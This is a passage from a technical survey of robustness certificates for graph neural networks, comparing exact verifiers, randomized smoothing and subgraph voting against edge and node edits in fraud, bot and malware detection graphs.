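These inequalities are exact for whole edges, since they force p = h when a = 1 and p = 0 when a = 0. For a half-deleted edge (a = 0.5) with h = 0 and limits of −1 and 1 on h, however, they allow any message from −0.5 to 0.5, although the true product is 0. These extra values can make the margin negative in the relaxed problem even when no real set of deletions would.

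*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* also describes a certificate by Jin and colleagues (2020) for classifying whole graphs. It covers both edge additions and deletions, but only for a network with a single graph convolution, a linear layer and average pooling. In a call graph, the single convolution combines each function's features only with those of its direct callers and callees.

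### One step by hand

Exact tools combine this kind of relaxation with intervals, which are simple to compute. Suppose node v receives the weighted messages 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3 over five incoming edges and adds a constant of −0.2. Its pre-activation, the value before the nonlinearity, is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6.

The attacker can delete at most two of the five edges. Deleting the messages 0.9 and 0.6 gives the lowest pre-activation, 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Deleting only the message −0.3 gives the highest, 2.1 − 0.2 = 1.9. The pre-activation therefore lies between 0.1 and 1.9 in all 16 possible graphs. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the output lies in the same interval.

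Without the budget, the attacker could delete all four positive messages, which would reduce the lower limit to −0.5. ReLU maps the interval [−0.5, 1.9] to [0, 1.9], and a solver must then consider the ReLU's on and off cases separately. The same is true for a budget of three, because the lower limit is then −0.3, which is also negative.

Suppose a target t has the score h_v + h_u − 1, where h_v is the output of v and h_u is the output of another node u, whose five messages have the same sizes as v's. Assume that the attacker can't change the edges from v and u to t. The score starts at 2.2. The intervals give a lower limit of 0.1 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.8, which is too low to certify t, because they allow two deletions at v and two more at u. If the total budget is two, the most damaging attack deletes the largest message at each node, which still leaves a score of 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4.

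A search can prove this without trying all 56 graphs. It fixes the fate of the two largest messages and recomputes the intervals with the deletions that remain:

| Largest message to v | Largest message to u | Deletions left | Lower limit on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Deleted | 0 | 0.4 |
| Deleted | Kept | 1 | 0.1 |
| Kept | Deleted | 1 | 0.1 |
| Kept | Kept | 2 | 0.2 |

All four limits are positive, so the verdict is certified. Three of them still count some deletions twice, but the error is now too small to matter.

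### Mixed-integer verification

Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, automate this kind of search with mixed-integer programming, which optimises over both yes-or-no and real-valued variables. Each candidate edge and each ReLU has a yes-or-no variable. The messages obey the four inequalities above, and the solver minimises the margin between the current class and a rival. Whenever the solver splits a case in two, it relaxes the yes-or-no variables that are still undecided. The relaxation therefore affects the running time but not the answer, provided the search finishes.

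SCIP-MPNN extends the open-source solver SCIP. Its static version computes the budget-aware intervals once, before the search, while its aggressive version recomputes them after each decision. In the aggressive version, keeping an existing edge uses no budget. In a six-node example, taking the budget into account narrows an interval from between −9 and 9 to between −4 and 9. These techniques let SCIP solve 266 more graph-classification problems. On robust cases, they also reduce SCIP's running time from 10 times that of Gurobi, a commercial solver, to 3 times.

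The tool covers networks in which each node sums its neighbours' weighted messages and applies ReLU. Its encoding treats the weights as constants, so it can't directly represent the toy detector's normalised matrix, whose entries change with the node degrees.

Hojny and colleagues allow both edge additions and deletions for whole graphs, with local and global budgets, but only deletions for single nodes in large graphs. Deletions can only shrink the neighbourhood that the network uses, so the solver can leave out the rest of the graph, whereas an added edge could bring in any node.

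### Adding one layer at a time

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents GNNev, which also handles networks that take the average or the maximum over neighbours. The attacker's best choice can differ between an average and a sum. For the five messages to v, the highest possible sum requires one deletion, but the highest possible average, 0.63, requires deleting the edges that carry −0.3 and 0.2. GNNev finds such limits exactly by considering each split of the budget between additions and deletions.

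GNNev first encodes only the last layer and lets the hidden values that feed it vary freely within their intervals. If no combination of those values changes the prediction, the node is robust and the search stops. Otherwise, GNNev adds the preceding layer and tries again, continuing if necessary until it has encoded the whole network. Starting with the last layer saves work because the neighbourhood usually grows quickly with each added layer. In the example of t, encoding the last layer alone is not enough to determine whether the node is robust, but adding the layer that contains v and u is.

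The tests below used three-layer networks, allowed only edge deletions and limited each check to 300 seconds. SCIP-MPNN ran with Gurobi. CiteSeer is a citation network like Cora, while MUTAG and ENZYMES are collections of small biochemical graphs, averaging 18 and 33 nodes respectively.

| Dataset | Checks | Budget | SCIP-MPNN: solved, average time | GNNev: solved, average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
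| Cora | 2,708 | 1 | 2,708, 13.8 s | 2,708, 5.1 s |
| Cora | 2,708 | 50 | 2,706, 13.7 s | 2,708, 7.8 s |
| CiteSeer | 3,312 | 50 | 3,305, 10.4 s | 3,295, 9.4 s |
| MUTAG | 188 | 1 | 188, 31.1 s | 188, 3.4 s |
| MUTAG | 188 | 5 | 106, 193 s | 148, 57.6 s |
| ENZYMES | 600 | 1 | 572, 118 s | 600, 36.3 s |
| ENZYMES | 600 | 5 | 35, 255 s | 152, 85.2 s |

A budget of 50 on Cora is less demanding than it appears, because the average paper there has only two incoming edges. Once the budget exceeds the number of edges in the neighbourhood, raising it adds no new graphs to check. On ENZYMES, where the result depends on every node, both tools fail in most cases with a budget of only five deletions.

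These comparisons tested each prediction against only one alternative class, because SCIP-MPNN tests only one. This guarantee is weak when there are seven classes, but it is full for a detector that only separates fraud from honest behaviour, where no other alternative exists.

### Searching without a general solver

Lu and colleagues' tool, Roblight, does not use a general-purpose solver. It marks every edge that the attacker might change as unknown and runs two quick tests. The first runs the network on the graph closest to the original that agrees with the edges decided so far. If the prediction changes, Roblight has found an attack. The second computes intervals that cover all possibilities for the unknown edges. If they rule out a change, Roblight stops searching that case. If neither test is conclusive, Roblight picks an unknown edge, preferably near the target, and examines the cases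 where it is present and absent. It stores intermediate results, so after each decision it updates only the affected nodes.

Roblight also tightens the intervals by multiplying messages by the weights before summing them. Suppose an unknown edge carries the features (1, 1) and the next step subtracts the second feature from the first. Bounding each feature separately allows a difference anywhere from −1 to 1. Subtracting first shows that the edge contributes 0 whether or not it is present.

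Lu and colleagues tested four-layer networks with 32 features per hidden layer, checking every node against budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 deletions. The averages cover only the checks that each tool finished within 300 seconds.

| Dataset and aggregation | Checks | Roblight: solved, average time | GNNev: solved, average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, sum | 10,832 | 10,826, 0.22 s | 8,122, 23.3 s |
| Cora, maximum | 10,832 | 10,813, 0.36 s | 7,092, 93.6 s |
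| Cora, average | 10,832 | 10,832, 0.11 s | 7,473, 24.0 s |
| CiteSeer, sum | 13,248 | 13,228, 0.13 s | 12,367, 15.2 s |

GNNev finished every Cora check on three-layer networks, but only three quarters of those on four-layer networks with sum aggregation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Roblight is faster than GNNev, and Lu worked on both tools.

Budget-aware intervals matter a lot for SCIP-MPNN but made almost no difference to Roblight's running time. This is probably because Lu and colleagues measured their effect with a budget of 10, and few nodes in these graphs have more than ten incoming edges, so the budget rarely rules anything out.

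Roblight can also compute exactly how many edge deletions a prediction can withstand. For the sum-based network on Cora, no set of deletions can change the prediction for 1,447 of the 2,708 papers. This count includes every paper without incoming edges, since deletions can't affect it. For another 580, a single deletion can change the prediction. Across all tests, the largest finite number of deletions a prediction could withstand was 11. According to Lu and colleagues, no earlier tool could compute these numbers exactly.

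For graph classification, Roblight allowed edge additions as well as deletions, with budgets of up to five edits. With sum aggregation, it finished all 1,128 checks on MUTAG in an average of 0.14 seconds each, and 3,556 of 3,600 on ENZYMES in an average of 3.7 seconds. Most of the completed checks found attacks, and only 58 on MUTAG and 160 on ENZYMES proved a prediction robust.

Exact methods also depend on correct software. Lu and colleagues avoided the Gurobi version of SCIP-MPNN because it can report that a solvable problem has no solution, which here means declaring a prediction robust when an attack exists. Mixed-integer solvers can in principle output a proof that a separate program checks, which would catch such errors. Liu and colleagues point out that Roblight can't produce such a proof.

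### Additions and real detection graphs

| Method | Edits | Networks | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bojchevski and Günnemann | Additions and deletions of fragile edges | PageRank-based | Exact for local budgets; lower limit with a global budget |
| Zügner and Günnemann | Deletions | Graph convolutional | Lower limit |
| Jin and colleagues | Additions and deletions | One graph convolution, average pooling | Lower limit |
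| SCIP-MPNN | Deletions for nodes; both for whole graphs | Sum | Exact |
| GNNev | Deletions, and additions from a chosen list | Sum, average, maximum | Exact for that list |
| Roblight | Tested with deletions for nodes and both for whole graphs | Sum, average, maximum | Exact |

Liu and colleagues used GNNev to verify nodes in two fraud graphs, Amazon and Yelp, with three-layer networks. They kept only one of Yelp's three edge types, which left 98,630 edges among 45,954 reviews. The version that Choi and colleagues attacked has 3.8 million edges. From each graph, Liu and colleagues tested 1,000 correctly classified nodes with between 2 and 200 nodes within three steps. This excluded nodes with larger neighbourhoods, which would require the most computation to verify.

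Their tests of additions were narrower still, because for each node the attacker could add only one particular incoming edge, chosen at random beforehand. GNNev finished all of these checks on both graphs, but the resulting certificates don't cover a fraudster who can choose the new link. Such an attacker could pick from 45,953 possible sources for each review, so a neighbourhood of 200 reviews has about 9 million candidate edges instead of 200. Liu and colleagues warn that a large set of fragile edges slows the tool down considerably.

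Deletions were also harder to verify on the fraud graphs than on the citation networks when the network used sums. With a budget of one deletion, the third-layer intervals had a mean width of 712 on Yelp, compared with 92 on Cora. When the network used averages, the mean width on Yelp was only 12. Narrower intervals make a verdict easier to check, but the average-based networks were less robust than the others on Amazon, Cora and CiteSeer.

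Denser graphs would be much harder to certify. Lu and colleagues found that on Cora, with sum aggregation and a budget of ten, Roblight's search took about 2^(0.29(n + 1)) steps on average, where n is the number of edges that the attacker can change. Each step took roughly 0.005 milliseconds. If the same rate held for a review with 168 incoming edges, the average in the full YelpChi graph, the search would take about 90 years, even before counting edges further away. But a budget of two deletions among those 168 edges allows only 14,197 graphs, few enough to check one by one.

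The bot attack described earlier, with one new account and one link, may be small enough for GNNev to check, although none of the reported tests covers a social-bot graph. If the graph already contains an account reserved for the attacker, a budget of one is enough, and a target with 40 neighbours has only 41 candidate edges. GNNev also accepts a range for each feature, so a single check could cover every profile the new account might have. Liu and colleagues tested feature changes and edge changes only separately, so the running time of the combined check is unknown.

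The feature ranges also matter for fraud detection. On Amazon, changing only the length of a username, within 1 to 10 characters, altered 29.1% of the average-based network's predictions. An edge certificate for one of those accounts would be correct but would not cover this kind of change.

These tools are even further from handling malware, and there are no reported results for them on call graphs. The largest whole-graph tests used graphs averaging 33 nodes, and a 33-node graph has 528 possible undirected edges. A program with 1,000 functions has 999,000 possible calls from one function to another. *PhantomCall* inserted thousands of functions.

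None of these methods covers poisoned training graphs, for which a defender needs the voting certificates mentioned earlier.

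## Certificates from random smoothing and from voting over subgraphs

Exact verification slows down on dense graphs because it has to trace every possible edit through the network's layers. An operator can avoid this by switching to a detector that runs the same network on many altered copies of the graph and reports the majority verdict. An edit that can alter only a limited share of the copies can change at most that share of the votes, however the network works internally. The guarantee covers only the majority verdict.

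### How far k edits can move the vote

Random smoothing runs the network on random copies of the graph. A simple scheme makes each copy by dropping each edge independently with probability β. An account's vote share p is the probability that the network flags it on such a copy.

If an attacker adds k links, the scheme drops all of them with probability β^k, and the resulting copy could have come just as easily from the original graph. Votes can differ only on the other copies, a share of 1 − β^k. The same limit holds for k deletions, because the scheme would have dropped those links from the original graph with probability β^k anyway. It also holds for any mix of additions and deletions totaling k.

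A two-class detector keeps flagging the account as long as the vote share stays above one half, so the condition for a certificate is

p − (1 − β^k) > 0.5

With β = 0.95, five edits can move the vote share by at most 0.226, so the account needs a share above 0.726. Fourteen edits could move it by 0.512, enough to overturn even a unanimous vote, so this rule can't certify any model beyond 13 edits.

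Treating additions and deletions separately gives lower thresholds. After k additions, at least a share β^k of the copies has the same distribution as before, so the new vote share is at least β^k p. For deletions, the copies of the original graph that lack all k links make up a share β^k. In the worst case, every vote against flagging the account comes from those copies, so the vote share after the attack is 1 − (1 − p)/β^k.

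| Edits (β = 0.95) | Vote share needed, any mix | Additions only | Deletions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.526 | 0.525 |
| 5 | 0.726 | 0.646 | 0.613 |
| 10 | 0.901 | 0.835 | 0.701 |
| 13 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.743 |
| 14 | impossible | impossible | 0.756 |

The limit of 13 edits thus comes from additions. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) points out that certificates against deletions are useful because the graph a platform observes may already contain links that an attacker added, and deleting those links would restore the clean graph. If an account is classified as honest and has a certificate against five deletions, up to five bought links made no difference to that classification.

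Dropping 95% of the links is practical only where accounts have many links. If all m neighbours of an account are suspicious, the toy detector flags the account on every copy that keeps at least one of its links, so p = 1 − β^m. For account t, which has two neighbours, β = 0.95 gives p = 0.0975, and the smoothed detector no longer flags t. Even with the best choice of β, the rule for additions can certify such an account against k new links only if it has at least about 3.4k suspicious neighbours, which means at least 4 for one new link and 86 for 25.

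### Votes from a finite sample

An operator can't run the network on every possible copy, so the certificate uses a lower confidence limit on p from a random sample. If the network flags an account on 78 of 100 copies, the 99% lower limit is about 0.67, which is too low to certify five edits at β = 0.95. If it flags the account on 780 of 1,000 copies, the limit is about 0.75, which is high enough.

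The confidence level applies to each certificate separately. If an operator checks all 45,900 reviews in YelpChi at 99% confidence, then on average up to 459 of the certified limits may be too high. Those certificates would be unsound even if no attack exists for the reviews.

Sampling also matters when the detector runs on the attacked graph. Even with a valid certificate, the true vote share may be only 0.51, and a small sample can then give the wrong majority. The deployed detector therefore needs either a large sample or a rule for close votes, such as abstaining.

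### Separate rates for additions and deletions

Deletion-only smoothing has a hard limit on how many added edges it can certify against, because copies of the original graph never contain the attacker's new edges. The votes therefore provide no evidence about how the network reacts to those edges. If the scheme also adds random edges, some copies will contain edges that the attacker might add.

The scheme can't use the same rate for adding and dropping links, because a sparse graph has far more missing links than existing ones. Bojchevski and colleagues give the example of Cora-ML, a citation network with 2,810 papers. Switching each pair of papers between linked and unlinked with probability 0.01 gives every paper about 28 random links, compared with an average of 6 real ones. They therefore drop existing links with probability p₋ and add missing ones with a much smaller probability p₊.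 In a test that covered both links and node features, they set p₋ to 0.4 and p₊ to 0.00002 for the links, which adds only about 79 random links to Cora-ML.

At these rates, a link that the attacker adds appears in 60% of the copies of the attacked graph but in only 0.002% of the copies of the original. A certificate must allow for the network changing its prediction whenever the link is present, unless the class wins more than 99.998% of the votes. At the paper's 99% confidence level, corrected for seven classes, proving such a share takes about 400,000 samples if the vote is unanimous, and Bojchevski and colleagues drew a million.

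For larger budgets, the method looks for the worst classifier consistent with the observed vote share. It sorts the possible copies by how much more likely they are to come from the original graph than from the attacked one, then assigns the class's votes to the copies at the top of the list. Only the edited pairs affect this ratio, so for k edits the copies fall into k + 1 groups, regardless of graph size. An earlier method needed a number of groups that grew with the square of the input size. On a set of images, the new grouping reduced the calculation from four days to 2.5 milliseconds, excluding the time to collect the votes. Certifying all the test papers in Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes, most of it spent collecting votes.

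The clearest measurements concern changes to node features, which in Cora-ML record the words in a paper's abstract. The table shows the largest number of changes that the method certified, averaged over all nodes:

| Rates for node features | Deletions | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| p₋ = p₊ = 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| p₋ = 0.6, p₊ = 0.01 | 10.0 | 3.4 |
| p₋ = 0.8, p₊ = 0.01 | 12.7 | 4.9 |
| p₋ = 0.8, p₊ = 0 | 18.7 | 2.1 |

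In the last row, the rule for additions allows at most three, because 0.8⁴ is less than one half. A small rate of random additions more than doubles the average.

Robustness was harder to certify against changes to links than against changes to features, and hardest against added links. Smoothing the features changed accuracy on unattacked data by at most two percentage points, but when the links were smoothed, accuracy fell as the smoothing rates rose. APPNP, a practical version of PPNP, withstood link edits better than a graph convolutional network or a graph attention network, although the attention network did best against feature changes. Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the three is really robust, especially to changes in the graph.

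They also compared smoothing with the earlier relaxation by Bojchevski and Günnemann on 50 nodes, allowing only deletions. Smoothing certified significantly more nodes, and the relaxation took more than 12 hours when the attacker could add links. However, the two methods certify different classifiers, since smoothing certifies the smoothed network and the relaxation certifies the network itself.

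### Equal noise for links and missing links

In *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2020) remove each link and add each missing link with the same probability, 0.3 by default. To certify a node, they consider only links at that node, so their noise doesn't affect the rest of the graph. On Cora, a noisy copy still gives the target node about 810 random links, compared with an average of four real ones.

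An edited pair is in its original state in 70% of the original graph's copies and in 30% of the attacked graph's copies. With two classes, certifying robustness to one edit requires a vote share above 78.6%, rising to 97.1% for five edits and 99.94% for 15. With 10,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote on Cora gives a lower limit of 99.91% on the vote share, which is too low to certify 15 edits.

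With 50,000 samples, the smoothed graph convolutional network reached a certified accuracy of 0.55 for five edits, 0.50 for ten and 0.49 for 15. Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes that the smoothed network classifies correctly and whose prediction is certified for the given number of edits. The certificate covers only changes to the target's own links, so it doesn't cover an attacker who diverts attention from a bot by linking a new account to one of the bot's neighbours.

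Raising the noise to 0.5 makes the copies independent of the real links at the target. The certified accuracy then stays the same for any number of edits, because the classifier relies only on the node's features. Wang, Jia and colleagues present the choice of noise rate as a trade-off between certified robustness and accuracy on unattacked graphs.

For the molecules in MUTAG, the certified accuracy was 0.45 for five and ten edits and 0.40 for 15. The test set contained about 19 graphs, so the drop is about one graph. MUTAG has two classes, and a classifier that always predicts the more common one would be right about half the time or more, however an attacker changed the links.

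Certified accuracy can be even more misleading in fraud detection. About 14.5% of the reviews in YelpChi are anomalous, so a detector that calls every review honest would have a certified accuracy of about 85% at any perturbation budget. An operator should therefore measure how many of the correctly flagged accounts have a certificate.

Wang, Jia and colleagues prove that their certified budget is the largest possible for this noise if the certificate assumes nothing about the network. For any larger budget, some network with the same vote limits would change its prediction or end in a tie. A better certificate has to use information about how the network works, such as which nodes can influence the target.

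### Intercepting messages from accounts the attacker controls

*Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that a k-layer network passes information only along paths of up to k links. It considers an attacker who can rewrite all the features of a limited number of nodes but can't change any links, such as someone who takes over several established accounts and replaces their profiles.

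The scheme drops each link with probability p_d and, with probability p_a, replaces all of a node's features with a fixed vector learned in training. An altered node can affect the target only if its features remain visible and at least one path to the target survives. The probability of this is (1 − p_d)(1 − p_a) for a direct neighbour and (1 − p_d)²(1 − p_a) for a node two links away with only one path to the target.

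Let Δ be the greatest probability that the target receives a message from any of the attacker's nodes. Scholten and colleagues assume that every such message changes the vote, so they certify the prediction if the leading class's vote share exceeds the next class's by more than 2Δ. Even a unanimous vote can be certified only if Δ is below one half.

One test on Cora-ML used p_d = 0.31 and p_a = 0.794. At these rates, a single altered neighbour reaches the target with probability 0.142, and a node two links away with probability 0.098. If the attacker's nodes act through separate paths, certificates are possible against at most four direct neighbours or six nodes two links away. The smoothed attention network was 79% accurate. It used a connection that always passes the target's own features to the final layer, so the certificate doesn't cover changes to those features, such as an account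 rewriting its own profile.

Distance gives less protection on a dense graph, where two accounts may share many neighbours. With ten shared neighbours, the chance that at least one two-link path survives is over 99%. Almost all the protection then comes from hiding the features, and the limit falls from six nodes to three. Scholten and colleagues found that removing some links from Cora-ML before smoothing improved the certificates considerably while accuracy stayed at about 80%. They assume that the attacker can't influence which links this step removes.

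The certificate needs far fewer samples than the method of Bojchevski and colleagues because the number of nodes it can certify has a fixed limit, which more precise vote shares can't raise. For example, when the scheme only hides features and p_a is 0.85, it can certify at most four nodes, because 0.85⁵ is below one half. On Cora-ML, the certificate reached its full strength with 2,000 samples and took 17 seconds, plus 8 seconds of preparation.

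Added links are a problem for this method because they create new paths, and the guarantee can't be calculated without knowing where those paths run. Dropping links does give guarantees against new accounts if the defender knows how they could connect to the target. Hiding features isn't enough, because a new account with hidden features can still change the network's output.

### Dividing the links into groups

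Voting over fixed subgraphs avoids sampling. In *GNNCert*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) developed such a certificate for classifying whole graphs, and they name malware and fraud detection among the applications. The procedure, as *AGNNCert* describes it, joins the identifiers of a link's two endpoints into one string and applies a hash function, which always turns the same string into the same number. The remainder after dividing this number by T determines which of T groups the link belongs to.

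Each subgraph contains all the nodes but only one group of links. The network classifies every subgraph, and the class with the most votes wins. A link's group depends only on its endpoints, so adding or removing a link never moves any other link to a different group. Each edit therefore changes one subgraph and at most one vote. The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the hash function.

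Suppose 30 subgraphs vote 22 to 8 to flag a program. One edit can move a vote from the leading class to the other, which reduces the gap by two. After six edits the vote is at worst 16 to 14, and after seven it is 15 to 15. The verdict is therefore safe against six edits, or seven if ties go to the class that was ahead. The proof in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* breaks ties in favour of the class with the smaller number. An operator who gives fraud the smaller number can certify some flagged accounts against one more edit, but honest accounts may be certified against one fewer.

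The result is certain because the operator can count every vote. But with T groups, even a unanimous vote can't certify more than (T − 1)/2 edits, unless ties are broken in favor of the predicted class. Increasing T raises this limit but leaves fewer links in each subgraph. With 30 groups, a YelpChi review with the average 168 links keeps between five and six of them per subgraph, while a typical paper in Cora-ML has no links in most subgraphs.

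GNNCert can also divide the node features into groups, so that each subgraph includes the features of only some nodes. With 30 groups of links and 10 groups of features, there are 300 votes. Editing one link then affects 10 votes, while changing the features of one node affects 30. If the vote is unanimous, the prediction stays the same under up to 14 link edits or changes to the features of up to four nodes.

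Xia and colleagues report that GNNCert outperformed three other methods on eight benchmark datasets, but GNNCert doesn't cover inserted nodes. Because every subgraph contains all the nodes, an inserted node, such as a new function in a program, would appear in every subgraph and could change every vote through the readout.

### Covering new accounts with one vote each

*AGNNCert* extends this voting to node classification and to attacks that insert nodes. If it divides the graph by edges, an inserted node with 100 edges can still affect up to 100 votes, so an attacker can exhaust the budget with a few well-connected nodes.

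The other version divides the graph by nodes. It replaces each undirected link with two directed ones and assigns all the links that leave a node to the same subgraph. A new account can then receive messages in any subgraph but send them in only one, so it changes at most one vote for any given account, however many links it has and whatever its features are.

*AGNNCert* reports certified accuracies of about 70% for node classification with a perturbation budget of 200 and about 60% for graph classification with a budget of 10. These are headline figures from tests on several benchmarks, and dividing the graph by edges or by nodes gave similar results. The budget in the edge-based version includes every edge attached to an inserted, deleted or altered node, while the node-based version counts each such node once.

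A budget of 200 requires at least 400 subgraphs. On a graph as sparse as Cora-ML, where an average paper has about six links, at most six of those subgraphs would contain a link that carries messages to that paper. Nearly all the votes would depend on the paper's own features. High certified accuracy at such a budget is good evidence that the features are informative, but it doesn't show that a detector can use links safely.

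How much performance a detector loses by relying on features instead of links depends on the graph. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, the network that ignored links came fairly close to BWGNN on Amazon but did little better than chance on T-Social. A certificate that requires removing most of the links on T-Social would probably leave the detector with little ability to find fraud.

*AGNNCert* also reports two larger tests, and describes the guarantees as promising and the amount of computation as acceptable. One test uses a graph of Amazon products that people buy together, with 2 million nodes and 51 million edges. The other uses Big-Vul, a collection of 10,900 C++ programs with vulnerabilities caused by programming mistakes. Neither test therefore measures how well the method certifies the detection of fraudulent accounts or malware.

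For poisoned training data, *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* applies the same division before training. Its method, PGNNCert, divides every training graph into S subgraphs and trains S classifiers, each on one subgraph from every graph. To classify a new graph, it divides that graph in the same way, and each classifier votes based on its own subgraph. If the votes are 22 to 8, no attack on the training data that changes at most six of the classifiers can change the prediction. The operator has to train and store S networks, and the guarantee applies to a test graph that the attacker hasn't changed.

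### Budgets of real attacks

The smallest attack described earlier hid a bot with one new account and one link. Random deletion can certify against this attack if it drops more than half of the links. At β = 0.7, an account with 40 links keeps an average of 12, and a vote share above 0.714 certifies the verdict. The new account's features don't matter, because an account without links can't affect any other account's vote. Voting over groups of nodes needs only three groups if the vote is unanimous. With 11 groups, a vote of 7 to 4 is enough.

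The average fraud gang on YelpChi could add about 25 reviews and 2,120 links. If a certificate treats all these links as equally dangerous, random deletion has to drop so many links that an average review, which has 168, keeps only 0.05 links on average. A certificate that accounts for the paths from the added links to the target needs fewer deletions. In a two-layer network that averages over neighbours, the gang's strongest option is roughly to attach 25 links to the target and divide the other 2,095 evenly among the target's neighbours. The operator would still have to drop about 98.7% of all links, leaving an average review with about two.

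Voting over nodes handles the same gang with 51 groups, because each new review changes at most one vote. With 51 groups the vote has to be unanimous, and a review keeps about three incoming links per subgraph. With 101 groups, a vote of 76 to 25 is enough, but a review keeps only 1.7 links. Dividing by links instead would take 4,241 groups and leave an average of 0.04 links per review in each. Voting over nodes might therefore be practical, but an operator would have to test how much accuracy remains with two or three links per review.

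Malware is harder. BagAmmo added between 1.2% and 20.5% of a program's original number of calls, depending on the detector. Because the required number of groups grows in proportion to the added calls, the number of original calls left in each subgraph depends only on this percentage. The table shows the most that can remain if the vote is unanimous:

| Attack | Random deletion | Voting over subgraphs |
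|---|---|---|
| One new account with one link, target with 40 links | fewer than 20 links at the target | 13 links at the target |
| Average YelpChi gang, target with 168 links | 2 links at the target | 3 links at the target |
| 1.2% more calls in a program | 58 calls in the whole program | 42 calls in the whole program |
| 20.5% more calls in a program | 3 calls in the whole program | 2 calls in the whole program |

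A detector is unlikely to recognise a program from two or three of its calls. The budget of 10 for whole graphs in *AGNNCert* is also well below the size of these attacks, since 1.2% of 5,000 calls is 60.

Inserted functions make the budget even harder to certify. *PhantomCall* added at least 2,500 functions per changed place to evade SAFE+GNN, and voting over subgraphs would need 5,001 groups of nodes to tolerate 2,500 insertions. A program with 1,000 functions can fill at most 1,000 groups, so most of the subgraphs would contain no calls from the original program. Randomly deleting calls doesn't help, because an inserted function still enters the average over all functions after it loses its calls. The smoothing scheme would have to remove whole functions at random, and it would have to remove more than 99.97% of them before even a unanimous vote could be certified against 2,500 insertions.

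## Testing a guarantee with attacks

The strongest attack found so far gives a lower limit on the most damage that any permitted set of edits could do to a prediction, and a certificate or stability bound gives an upper limit. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) expresses these limits in terms of robustness instead of damage. This reverses them, so the certificate gives a lower limit on the number of edits a prediction can withstand, and the attack gives an upper limit.

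The averaging detector described earlier flags an account with 101 suspicious and 67 honest neighbours, and the row-change bound certifies that verdict against 18 new links. An attack that links the account to others at random, 60% of whom look honest, needs about 170 links to remove the flag. The flag actually survives any 33 new links, but 34 links to honest-looking accounts remove it. Most of the gap between 18 and 170 comes from the weak attack, but an operator who knew only those two numbers could not tell. An operator who sees a wide gap should therefore strengthen both the attack and the bound, or run an exact verifier on accounts with few links.

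If an attack succeeds within a certified budget, the proof may contain an error, or the code may not compute what the proof describes. The attack may also have used a change that the threat model excludes, such as opening a new account when the certificate assumes a fixed set of accounts. The theorem then still holds, but it doesn't protect the operator against that attack. With randomized smoothing, sampling error is another possible cause, though it becomes unlikely if fresh samples produce the same failed certificate.

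A developer can find some errors with little computation by testing a bound on small graphs. Four accounts can form only 64 different graphs, so the developer can compare the bound with the true change on all of them.

### Expected change for the features a graph has

The filter bounds based on the operator norm cover every possible vector of node values. Zhang and colleagues instead average over the values that the nodes are likely to have. Let E_g = g(S) − g(Ŝ) be the difference between the filters before and after the attack. Let K be the second-moment matrix of the features, whose entry K_uv is the average product of the values at u and v. For a random vector x of node values, the expected squared change is

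E[‖E_g x‖²] = ⟨K, E_gᵀE_g⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results. The formula follows because the squared length is a sum of terms x_u x_v (E_gᵀE_g)_uv, and averaging replaces each x_u x_v with K_uv. It is exact for edits of any size.

The formula is easy to check by hand for the adjacency matrix. Suppose every value is 1 or −1 and an attacker links u to both v and w. The output at u changes by x_v + x_w, and the outputs at v and w each change by x_u. The expected squared change is 4 + 2K_vw, which is 6 if v and w always have the same value, 4 if their values are unrelated, and 2 if they always differ. Two new links with no account in common always give 4.

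If the attacker deletes the link to v and adds one to w, the result is 4 − 2K_vw. Replacing a neighbour with one of the opposite value therefore does the most damage. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain the success of DICE, an older attack that removes links within communities and adds links between them.

The example also shows how an attack that considers all possible features can miss the worst harm to the actual ones. The operator norm of the change is √2 if the two links share an account and 1 if they don't, so an attack that maximises the norm picks the shared pair. That pair does the most harm when v and w have equal values, but real features may never look like that. If v and w always differ, the squared change is only 2 for the shared pair, compared with 4 for links that don't share an account.

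The two measures can differ greatly. If x has length 1 and is equally likely to point in any direction, the expected squared change is ‖E_g‖_F²/n, while the worst case is ‖E_g‖². For one edited link among 10,000 accounts, the expected squared change is 0.0002 and the worst case is 1.

### The multilayer bound

For a network with L layers, let d be the number of input features, W the product of the weight norms, and C a limit on the filter's norm before and after the attack. If the nonlinearities never increase distances and leave zero unchanged, the published bound on the expected squared change is

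d C^(2L−2) W² [(L − 1)‖E_g‖² tr(K) + ⟨K, E_gᵀE_g⟩]

where tr(K) is the average squared length of a feature vector over all nodes. The second term in the brackets uses the statistics of the original features. In later layers the features have already passed through the network, so the first term falls back on the operator norm.

As printed, this bound is false. A counterexample is four accounts linked in a ring, each with the value 1/2, and a network whose two layers just add up the neighbours' values. Each layer doubles the values, so the output is 4 times the input. If an attacker adds the two missing links, each layer triples the values and the output is 9 times the input. The input has length 1, so the squared change in the output is (9 − 4)² = 25. But with C = 3 and ‖E_g‖ = 1, the bound is 9 × (1 + 1) = 18.

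The proof goes wrong where it splits the change at each layer into new and inherited error. It adds their squared lengths but omits the cross term, which matters when both errors point the same way. Multiplying the bound by L repairs it, giving 36 in this example. The repaired bound is never larger than the squared worst-case bound of Kenlay and colleagues for a graph convolutional network, but it is at most 50% smaller for two layers and 10% smaller for ten.

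### Attacking the expected change

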